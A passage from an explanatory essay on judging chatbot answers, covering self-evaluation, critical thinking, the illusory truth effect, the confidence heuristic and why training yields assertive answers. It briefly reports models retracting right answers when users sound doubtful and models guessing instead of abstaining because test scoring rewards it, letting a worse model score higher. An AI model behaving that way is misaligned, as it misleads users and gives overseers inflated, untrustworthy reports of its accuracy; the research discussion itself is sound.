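A chatbot asked to evaluate its own answer may list its assumptions, raise objections and reach a verdict, which can look like thorough critical thinking. But the verdict comes from the same source as the answer, so the tenant still has to decide whether to believe it. Whatever caused the original mistake may also affect the evaluation. If the model learned the old rule on notice periods and doesn't search for the new one, it will probably judge its answer by the old rule.

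The value of the verdict depends on how much more often the model confirms its right answers than its wrong ones. Suppose that, when asked to check, it confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones (these figures are invented). A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises the tenant's confidence that the answer is right from 63% to 67%. A retraction is much stronger evidence, because the model withdraws 20% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. It lowers the tenant's confidence from 63% to 30%.

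A retraction loses most of this value if the model tends to retract answers whenever a user sounds doubtful. If it withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones, a retraction lowers the tenant's belief in the answer only to 59%. Asking for a check in neutral words is therefore better than suggesting that the answer is wrong. A model that can detect its own uncertainty would give more useful verdicts, but the user would need outside evidence that it can.

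Handing the evaluation to a model is sometimes reasonable, because a strong model may find flaws that a tenant with no legal knowledge would miss. But accepting its evaluation means trusting it as an evaluator, so the tenant still has to judge whether that trust is warranted.

The request works best when it leads to something the user can easily check. The tenant could ask for the exact sentence in the government's guidance and a link to the page, then open the page and read it there. The chatbot does the searching, but the tenant doesn't rely on its assessment of its own answer.

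### Is the distinction only verbal?

Ennis and the Delphi panel both included judging the credibility of sources in critical thinking. Source vigilance might therefore seem to be just one part of critical thinking, and the distinction between them only a difference in terminology.

The objection is right about some cases. A tenant who deliberately asks how a chatbot could know about a law that changed in May is both judging a source and thinking critically, so either name fits. But the broad definitions describe what good thinkers do and leave out what prompts them to start. A user may notice that something is wrong and ignore it, or notice nothing and check anyway, like an auditor who inspects every tenth invoice.

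These users need different help. A reminder to check legal answers could protect someone who would otherwise notice nothing wrong. Someone who already doubts an answer but has a deadline in ten minutes needs more time or a quicker way to check it.

Pasquinelli and colleagues object to broad definitions for a different reason. They ask how a course that taught every skill on the Delphi panel's list, from interpretation and analysis to presenting arguments and self-correction, would differ from one that taught thinking and expression in general. They also think vague advice can mislead. "Be ready to change your mind" is bad advice about a belief backed by strong evidence, and people who question everything may never decide anything.

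The journal article *Naturalizing Critical Thinking* (2021) defines critical thinking narrowly, as the ability to assess how good the available information is as a basis for a decision and to calibrate one's confidence accordingly. It describes mechanisms present in early childhood as "natural building blocks of critical thinking". The longer report on this framework treats epistemic vigilance as one cognitive basis of critical thinking. Another is metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to sense how likely one is to be right.

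Pasquinelli and colleagues distinguish three levels of critical thinking. Natural critical thinking uses the criteria that people apply spontaneously, often without awareness. Advanced critical thinking adds better criteria for the sources and subjects that every citizen encounters, and expert critical thinking adds specialised knowledge. At the natural level, the tenant might remember that the chatbot was wrong last week. A tenant at the advanced level would know that legal rules depend on date and place, and would look for an official source. A housing solicitor could read the legislation itself.

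This account fits the experiments with preschoolers better than the idea that people think critically only after training. It also gives teachers a clear aim, since researchers can measure whether students' confidence matches the quality of the information. But it extends the term "critical thinking" to unconscious processes, so readers of a report that someone "thought critically" would no longer know whether that person had deliberated.

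The report describes its list of mechanisms as incomplete and its framework as a draft. Even if vigilance is the foundation, it is unclear how much teaching people better criteria changes what they notice automatically. A student might learn in class to ask for the date of a law and still feel no doubt about an undated answer at home.

### Epistemia and epistemic literacy

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc think that generative AI requires more than critical thinking. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

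A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot does the searching, selecting and explaining itself and gives one finished answer, which can leave out disagreements between the sources. Some researchers worry less that the answer may be wrong than that the user no longer has to evaluate anything to get it.

The three researchers base their argument on comparing human and machine judgement at seven stages: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. For example, people interpret words together with tone of voice and facial expression, while a model given a transcript lacks these cues and may mistake sarcasm for sincerity. At the metacognitive stage, people monitor their own errors, whereas the researchers think language models have only "forced confidence".

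Some of their claims go too far, including the claim that search and other added tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". In the tests of web links described earlier, a tool for testing links made the models' references more accurate.

Concern about epistemia also resembles an old complaint about believing other people. John Locke wrote that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Thomas Reid thought people are entitled to believe what others tell them, and Sperber and colleagues trace the disagreement through to present-day philosophy. Someone who relies on a printed train timetable also gets an answer without the labour of judgement, and nobody thinks this is a problem.

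The worry about epistemia must therefore be that the user would have accepted the answer whether or not it was reliable, not just that the user did no work. Passengers trust timetables partly because they have used them to catch trains before, and they would soon find out if the times were wrong. A tenant who believes a chatbot about notice periods may have no such experience.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the danger but describes it differently. A language model supplies conclusions without the reasoning behind them, and it also reproduces the visible form of good reasoning, including definitions, counterarguments and qualifications. The article calls the result "epistemic schizologia". On this view, generated text has meaning but is detached from the practices that could justify its claims, such as collecting evidence and interpreting it within institutions. A chatbot may list the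 same exceptions as a housing lawyer, but the lawyer knows them from reading the law. This suggests tracing each important claim back to a practice that could justify it, as the tenant does by finding the official guidance.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged answers from several language models over three rounds. The study concluded that errors result from both plausible text and the shortcuts people use to interpret it. If so, the same wrong answer might mislead a tenant in a hurry but not a housing adviser, and the model's error rate alone would not reflect this difference.

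Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc want "epistemic literacy" to complement critical thinking and to keep judgement a human practice for which somebody is accountable. Ennis's definition may already cover much of this, but their proposal draws attention to choices people make before they have an answer to assess. For example, the tenant might have done better to open the government's guide first, however carefully they evaluated the chatbot's reply.

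Users may give these early choices little thought. Lee and colleagues classified how 319 workers described their critical thinking. Of these, 125 mentioned checking output against objective criteria, such as whether a program ran, and only 6 mentioned working out their goals before using the tool. This is weak evidence because the survey collected examples in which people had used AI, so it would have missed most occasions when someone considered using it and decided not to.

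### Surveys of people who use AI

Several surveys have examined whether people who use or trust AI more think less critically. They cover deliberate thinking, or what people say about it, but not the automatic side of vigilance.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and their habits of thought. The questions on critical thinking covered two elements of the Delphi definition, openness to other views and scepticism about evidence.

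Students who trusted AI more used it more (a coefficient of 0.64), and those who used it more reported less critical thinking (−0.41) and less reflection on their own understanding (−0.66). They also reported less of a wish to understand why things work, though this link was weaker (−0.21). The coefficients are in standard deviations, so a student whose use was one standard deviation above average would tend to score 0.41 standard deviations below average on critical thinking. Previous experience with AI didn't seem to protect students.

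In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich studied 666 people of various ages and education levels to find out whether people who use AI think less critically because they hand mental work to it, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the survey included both performance-based measures of critical thinking and self-reports, and Gerlich interviewed 50 participants. People who used AI tools more often tended to score lower on critical thinking.

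Neither study shows that using AI caused the difference. Students who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more to avoid it, which would produce the same correlations. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they can report only associations, although much of their paper describes the "effects" of AI use. Showing an effect would require at least a study that followed the same students over time, and preferably an experiment that assigned some of them to use AI.

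Education could also explain Gerlich's result. In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that mistakenly duplicated another, and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. The corrected table covers "deep thinking activities", and in the analysis by education and gender, education accounts for about 86% of the variation in these activities, an unusually strong relationship for a survey. If educated participants also used AI less, a correlation between AI use and critical thinking could largely reflect their education.

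Lee and colleagues studied individual tasks instead of people's general habits. Their participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, gave 936 usable examples of tasks they had used it for and reported thinking critically in 555 (59%). Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point of confidence would correspond to a chance of about 43%.

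People's confidence in their own ability to do the task had the opposite relationship, with each additional point associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no measurable difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. These results fit only part of the account of how people resolve clashes. Confident workers have beliefs that an AI answer can contradict, so we would expect them to stop and think more often. We might also expect people to reject output from a tool they don't trust without much thought, but someone who needs the output for a job has a reason to check it instead.

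Self-confidence seems to help only when it is about the task itself. Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who were confident with computers, liked new technology and tolerated risk were more prone to disengage. Being comfortable with a tool doesn't give users the knowledge to spot its mistakes, so skill with a chatbot may be a poor sign of how well someone checks the chatbot's answers.

The workers also said that AI reduced the effort of comprehension in 79% of examples and of evaluation in 55%. Lee and colleagues offer four explanations: people may have done as much critical thinking but with help, handed it to the AI, done less of it, or confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Only some of these are a cause for concern. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's output was correct, so people who checked less when they trusted the AI may have been right to, if it did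 those tasks well.

*Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content* (Dziubanovska and Maslii, 2025) measured critical thinking with a test rather than self-ratings. In the study, 210 economics students at a Ukrainian university took an adapted version of the Watson–Glaser test, which covers drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments. The students also rated how often they checked AI answers, how much they doubted them, and how willing they were to consult teachers or classmates.

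Students who said they checked AI answers more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.59), and so did those who were more willing to consult others (0.39). Doubt had a weaker positive correlation with scores (0.28). The researchers then used all three habits together to predict which students were among the 54 high scorers. Higher ratings for checking and consulting each raised the predicted odds, but more doubt lowered them by 23% per standard deviation. The researchers conclude that doubt is a sign of critical thinking only when a student acts on it.

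We would expect this pattern if vigilance produces doubt and critical thinking adds checking. But the evidence is thin. The study didn't directly compare students who doubted and checked with students who only doubted. Doubt was associated with higher scores when considered alone, and with lower scores only after the calculation held checking and consulting constant. Such reversals can be unstable when the habits are correlated, as these probably were. The questionnaire's item on doubting AI answers also mentioned looking for arguments to confirm or disprove them, so it didn't measure doubt alone. The model's predictions were also only modestly accurate. Given one high scorer and one other student, it would rank the high scorer higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

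The test also covers only part of what an AI user needs. Its deduction questions ask whether a conclusion follows from the information given. A student could answer all of them correctly and still mistakenly believe that the Tenancies (Sale of Property) Act 2023 exists.

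## Why fluent writing is a poor guide to truth

A sentence about the invented Tenancies (Sale of Property) Act 2023 can be as easy to read as one about a real Act. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy a message feels to take in. Their experiments since the 1970s have found that this ease makes people more inclined to believe a message, though usually only slightly.

### How ease becomes a feeling of truth

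Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" and doesn't know whether it's true can still judge it by how easy it felt to read. According to *Illusory implications*, people tend to judge things more favourably when thinking about them is easy.

Readers can notice that a sentence is easy to read without knowing why. They may have seen it before, it may fit what they already know, the wording may be simple or the print may be clear. Clear print has no bearing on whether a claim is true, but a reader who doesn't think about the print may take the ease as a sign that the claim is right.

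Some psychologists give memory a larger role. According to their "referential theory", reading a claim strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, and the claim later seems true because those concepts fit together. Both explanations could be right, and under either one, a claim can start to seem true even though the reader has learned nothing about whether it is.

### Repetition and legibility

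Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how confident they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure claims about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects was true or false. Participants came back twice, at two-week intervals, and some of the claims appeared every time. Participants became more confident that these repeated claims were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the others did not change.

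Repetition makes people more likely to believe a statement, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing from the literature. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41). In Hassan and Barber (2021), *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, belief kept rising through up to 27 repetitions, though each one added less than the last.

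Repeating a claim can make it more believable even when the wording changes. In the 16 results where the second version kept only the gist of the first, Ye and colleagues found an effect at least as large as with exact repetition. A chatbot that opens with "two months", explains the rule and closes with "so you have two months" might therefore make its answer slightly more believable just by restating it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments repeated separate statements, not points within one answer.

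Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, made statements easier or harder to read by changing the text color. They didn't use repetition because it also changes what people remember. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often.

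The difference was very small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) put it at 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the effect of repetition. Later experiments on visual contrast have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026). The evidence that repetition increases belief is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ease of reading does so by itself. People who worry about chatbots' fluent prose often cite both kinds of experiment as if they were equally strong evidence.

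### Knowledge neglect

Repeating a claim can make people believe it more, even when they know enough to recognise it as false. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition would affect only claims whose truth people didn't know, but in 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that it also raised belief in claims that most people could recognise as true or false. They called this "knowledge neglect" because people have the relevant knowledge but don't use it.

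Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, readers search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the second, ease comes first and can stop them from using what they know. Let *K* be the probability that a search of memory produces the right answer, *F* the probability that a reader relies on ease and so answers "true", and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when there is nothing else to go on. The probability of calling a false claim true is then:

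knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × (*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*)

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

In an invented example, *K* is 0.8, *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. Acceptance of false claims then rises from 11% to 13% if knowledge comes first, and from 19% to 37% if ease comes first. Both explanations predict that acceptance of true claims rises from 91% to 93%, so they can be distinguished only by acceptance of false claims. If knowledge comes first, discrimination (the gap between acceptance of true and false claims) stays at 80 points, and repetition only makes people readier to say "true". If ease comes first, the gap shrinks from 72 points to 56.

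The data from 2015 favoured the second explanation, but newer work has made this less certain. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised both models, partly to allow that recognising a falsehood may be harder than confirming a truth. Neither revised model was clearly better on seven existing datasets. The researchers then ran an experiment with 198 people that included blatantly implausible claims, and the knowledge-first model fitted well and the ease-first model poorly. Schmidt and Heck's three experiments pointed the other way, suggesting that repetition makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones, but they did not rule out the knowledge-first model.

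The order of the two processes is therefore unsettled, but knowledge clearly protects people only partly. In the experiment with 198 people, repetition raised belief in the implausible claims by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible false claims and 0.37 for true ones. In a second experiment, a helpful hint shown just before each claim made people much more accurate but didn't measurably reduce the effect of repetition. People called a few more of the repeated claims true, which doesn't mean they came to believe things they knew to be absurd.

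### What warnings can do

In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told participants about the effect of repetition and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they also advised people to consider whether they had already seen a statement, but the warning made no significant difference. In the second, they added reminders and questions that checked whether people had understood the warning, and the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

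Researchers can also warn people before they start reading that some of the statements are false, without mentioning repetition. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* reports three experiments in which this warning cut the effect of repetition by more than half. The difference remained three to six days later. A warning given after the first reading, just before people judged the statements, had no detectable effect.

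Ye and colleagues found less benefit from early warnings. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that gave a warning and 0.44 in studies that didn't, and the difference was not significant. But the studies also differed in many other ways, so experiments that vary only the warning are better evidence about what it does.

Judging a claim immediately seems to help more than a warning. Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised belief by 0.10 standard deviations when participants had rated each statement's truth on first reading it, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task instead. Some primary studies suggest that this protection fades after about two days. For someone using a chatbot, the best time to ask whether an answer is right is probably when they first read it, before it becomes familiar.

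### The case for trusting ease

In 2010, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued that fluency is useful evidence of truth where people meet true statements more often than false ones. For example, nearly everyone who names the capital of France says Paris, so the familiar answer is the right one. A person who can't remember where they learned it loses little by trusting that familiarity. The feeling misleads when the right answer changes, as it did with notice periods.

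Unkelbach had also found that people can learn to associate ease with falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants trained on statements that followed this pattern later judged easier statements less true. The effect carried over from statements in easy-to-read colours to repeated statements. This supports the view that people learn the link between ease and truth from experience. Silva and colleagues found the link harder to reverse when the training used repetition instead of colour, perhaps because people have more experience of repetition as a sign of truth.

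Another reason to treat good writing as evidence is that it used to take effort and skill. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. Before language models became common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a programmer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Judging applicants by their writing was sensible, at least in this market, because tailored applications came from people who had put in more effort, and those people were more likely to finish the job.

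### What a chatbot changes

Suppose a human writer expresses 70% of their true claims and 35% of their false ones fluently (all figures are invented). Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a reader's belief in a claim from 50% to 67%. Clumsy writing occurs in the other 30% of true claims and 65% of false ones, so it lowers the reader's belief from 50% to 32%.

Suppose a chatbot writes fluently when stating 98% of its true claims and 97% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should still think so, to within a percentage point, after seeing it stated fluently. The reader also loses clumsy writing as a warning sign, because only two or three answers in a hundred are clumsy. This is the clearest case of what Maynard calls an honest non-signal.

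An accurate chatbot can still mislead a reader who treats its fluency as evidence. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who knows this and then applies the human ratio of 2 will think each fluent answer is 95% likely to be right. This cuts their estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 5%, so they will skip some checks that are worth making. The remedy is to leave the estimate at 90%, because fluency that carries no information is no reason to raise or lower it.

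When readers can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote something, people who write well because they know the subject also get less credit for it. If half of all texts come from the human writer above and half from the chatbot, 84% of true claims and 66% of false ones are fluent. The ratio falls to 1.3, so fluent writing raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to only 56%.

Galdin and Silbert found something similar on Freelancer.com. After language models spread, tailored applications no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. When they simulated a market in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

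### Polish, ease and completeness

People who call a chatbot's answer "fluent" may mean polished prose, ease of processing or apparent completeness. Polish is a property of the text and consists of correct grammar, clear organisation and a professional style. Ease of processing is an experience, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. A polished lease can be very hard to read, and an answer of just "two months" is easy to read without being polished. Apparent completeness is the impression that nothing has been left out. An answer that lists notice periods for arrears, damage and a sale may give this impression even if it doesn't mention that the rules apply only in England.

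The classic experiments made single sentences easier to process by repeating them or showing them more clearly, so they don't show what happens when a whole page of prose is better written. Experiments on AI text come closer to testing the effect of polished writing, but those described here don't separate it from the effects of the text's other features.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 non-experts rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers wrote the false summaries to match the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. In one, they credited the invention of silk to the court of a Hua dynasty that never existed. Without any label or other help, people rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance.

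Zhang and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", and some participants said they judged the texts by how they were written. But every text was equally polished, so the result can't show that polish made participants believe them. Participants might have believed clumsily written versions just as often, since most people know little about the history of silk.

The study may also understate how well people could tell true texts from false ones. In the version without labels, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false ones about silk or matcha tea. In another version, where a banner labelled the text as AI-generated, the topics were swapped, and people rated the true texts 1.66 points higher than the false ones. Both results would follow if people found the quantum text about 1.1 points less believable whether or not it was true, and otherwise rated true texts about 0.6 points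 higher, with or without a banner. In that case, people could tell true from false slightly even without labels, but the difference in topics hid it.

A third version added a panel showing how many of a text's claims had support from sources. The gap between true and false texts grew to 4.15 points, although topics differed here too. The researchers had set the panel to be always right. In a test, the automated score meant to run it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A display of evidence can change what people believe, but it helps only if it is accurate.

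In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had AI models pass texts along a chain, each model rewriting the important parts for the next, 100 times in a row. One of the originals, a news story about library repairs, contained 26 trackable details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, survey figures and qualifications disappeared.

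People who read the final texts rated them more credible and more polished than people who read the originals, but remembered fewer facts. They also found the final texts less balanced, so they seem to have trusted them more despite noticing part of what was missing. This is the best evidence here that AI rewriting can make a text more believable while making it less informative. It doesn't show that polish was responsible, because the rewriting also changed the length, tone and amount of detail. The final texts had also passed through 100 models, which few texts do before anyone reads them.

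Neither experiment varied apparent completeness by itself. That would require changing whether an answer seems to cover everything while keeping its style and facts constant, which is difficult because a fuller answer is usually longer, and length can also raise users' confidence. In a related study, *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, people rated unfamiliar statements more credible when the surrounding statements were obviously true than when they were obviously false. Several correct sentences about deposits and repairs could likewise make a wrong notice period more believable.

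### Are readers learning to discount polish?

If people learn from experience that writing that is easy to read is more likely to be true, experience with chatbots could teach them that it no longer is. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have learned something similar quickly. In April 2023, the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52% after the tool was introduced. The fall began within a month and also applied to letters written without the tool.

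The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, as we would expect if they knew the applicants well enough to notice the change. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool, however, so the tool may not be the only cause. The researchers also measured shared keywords, not polish, and a clumsy letter can match a job closely. Still, these were real decisions with money at stake, and they suggest that people can stop relying on a feature of writing once it becomes easy to produce.

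Feedback produced a related change in a laboratory study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). Participants saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by AI. They found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right made this mistake less. All participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was true, so the study shows only that people can revise one belief about what readable prose indicates.

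Readers may also get used to smooth prose. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, ease reliably affects belief only when people see easy and difficult items together. If so, someone who reads only chatbot answers may stop noticing how smooth they are, and smoothness would give a wrong answer no advantage over a right one. The advantage would return when they compared the chatbot's answer with something harder to read, such as the text of the Housing Act.

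## Why an assertive tone is a poor guide to truth

The chatbot told the tenant "at least two months" without an "I think" or a "probably". With those words, the answer would have been just as fluent but would have had less expressed confidence, which is how sure a speaker sounds rather than how likely the speaker is to be right. Listeners treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. They have some reason to do this with people, but much less with a chatbot.

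### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how many forecasts students thought they had got right. Price and Stone call this shortcut the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

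Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise. One gives every stock a 70% chance and the other gives every stock 95%. Seven rise, so the second adviser knew no more than the first. An investor who believed the second would have expected nine or ten to rise, and might have risked too much on each.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Reflective thinking made no difference, however, when the situation was highly certain. For example, nobody can be sure of next year's share prices, so an adviser who claims to be looks naive. But an expert can know the notice period on a tenancy, so even a reflective tenant may expect a good answer to sound sure.

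### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that speakers lose more credibility for being wrong when they sounded sure. If the answer is four months, someone who said "It's definitely two months" will lose more credibility than someone who said "Two months, I think". Without this penalty, every speaker would sound sure in order to persuade, and listeners would learn to ignore it. The penalty gives speakers a reason to save their confidence for claims they have good grounds for, which gives listeners a reason to believe confident claims.

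This works only if listeners punish confident mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. As Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty, and in half the versions mistakenly said that a thief had left a room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was.

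In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident one more credible. The first experiment had only about 12 students per version, but the second produced the same reversal with a different story.

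Vullioud and colleagues found the reversal in three experiments in which two people gave participants the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. Two experiments also included advisers whom participants had followed because they seemed competent. After giving bad advice, these advisers lost less trust than the confident ones did. This comparison is the best evidence for the commitment account, because disappointment alone should have reduced trust in both kinds of adviser equally.

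Judging whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy may take some maturity. In four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults discredited speakers whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Listeners also consider whether the speaker had good grounds for being sure. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, imagine a witness who confidently misidentifies a car passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. In their experiments, participants regained trust in a confident speaker who was wrong but had strong evidence, and lost trust in one who was right but had weak evidence. A tenant who discovers the chatbot's mistake might excuse it, because two months was the right answer for decades. But the chatbot could have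 searched for the current rule, and we would not readily excuse a solicitor who hadn't checked it.

The penalty also depends on how a speaker expresses confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had participants compare a confident person with a cautious one and then showed them how each had performed. Participants judged overconfident people less favourably than cautious ones if they had stated their confidence in words, but more favourably if they had shown it through manner, such as posture or tone of voice, except when that manner clearly referred to a claim that could prove false. Tenney and colleagues explain that confidence shown through manner is deniable, since nobody can say whether a loud voice means 70% or 95% sure.

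When a chatbot says "two months" without hedging, it makes a definite claim, so a user who finds that the claim is wrong can blame the chatbot for a specific error. The orderly, unhesitating style of the whole answer is more like a loud voice, and it may continue to impress users after they find a mistake. This is a guess, because the participants in these experiments were not judging chatbots.

### When errors go unnoticed

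MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat a speaker's confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when that evidence is missing or costs something. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% sure.

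When participants learned the right answer after each guess, the adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how much they followed the advice. They followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and rated confident but inaccurate advisers as the least credible.

A second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Participants who got no feedback moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way to the adviser's figure if the adviser was confident, and 60% if the adviser was unsure. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, since these participants couldn't see it. Another group could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out whether the adviser was right, when a perfect guess earned two. Of the participants with an unsure adviser, 53% bought this information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

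Confidence therefore makes people more likely to follow an inaccurate adviser and less likely to look for evidence that the adviser is wrong. Under the earlier rule for when to check, a confident tone lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error, so the reader skips checks that are worth making.

Like the second study's participants, people who ask chatbots questions usually get no feedback or have to spend time to get it. They don't lose trust in a chatbot over errors they never discover, and even if one user stops believing confident answers, the model will answer the next user in the same tone. The threat of losing credibility keeps people's confidence roughly in line with their knowledge, but whether a chatbot's tone matches its accuracy depends on how developers train it.

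### Why training produces assertive answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January, read in the day-first format they had requested), all of them wrong. To explain such answers, Kalai and colleagues first address why models make errors and then why they don't say "I don't know" instead.

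The first step concerns the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has never read. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues proved that, roughly,

rate of false answers ≥ share of the facts in the training text that appear there exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things that turn up only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many cases of people saying "I don't know". It doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong.

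Later training teaches a model, to some extent, to admit that it doesn't know, but two parts of the process push the other way. One is human ratings. A rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback, who found confident advisers more credible whether or not they were accurate. If raters use the confidence heuristic, they will prefer assertive answers, and the model will learn to give more of them. This is an inference from how people treat human advisers.

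The other is the scoring of tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points instead. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). At 20% confidence, any penalty above a quarter of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

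| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 20% confidence | At 60% | At 95% | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". This can make a worse model look better. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

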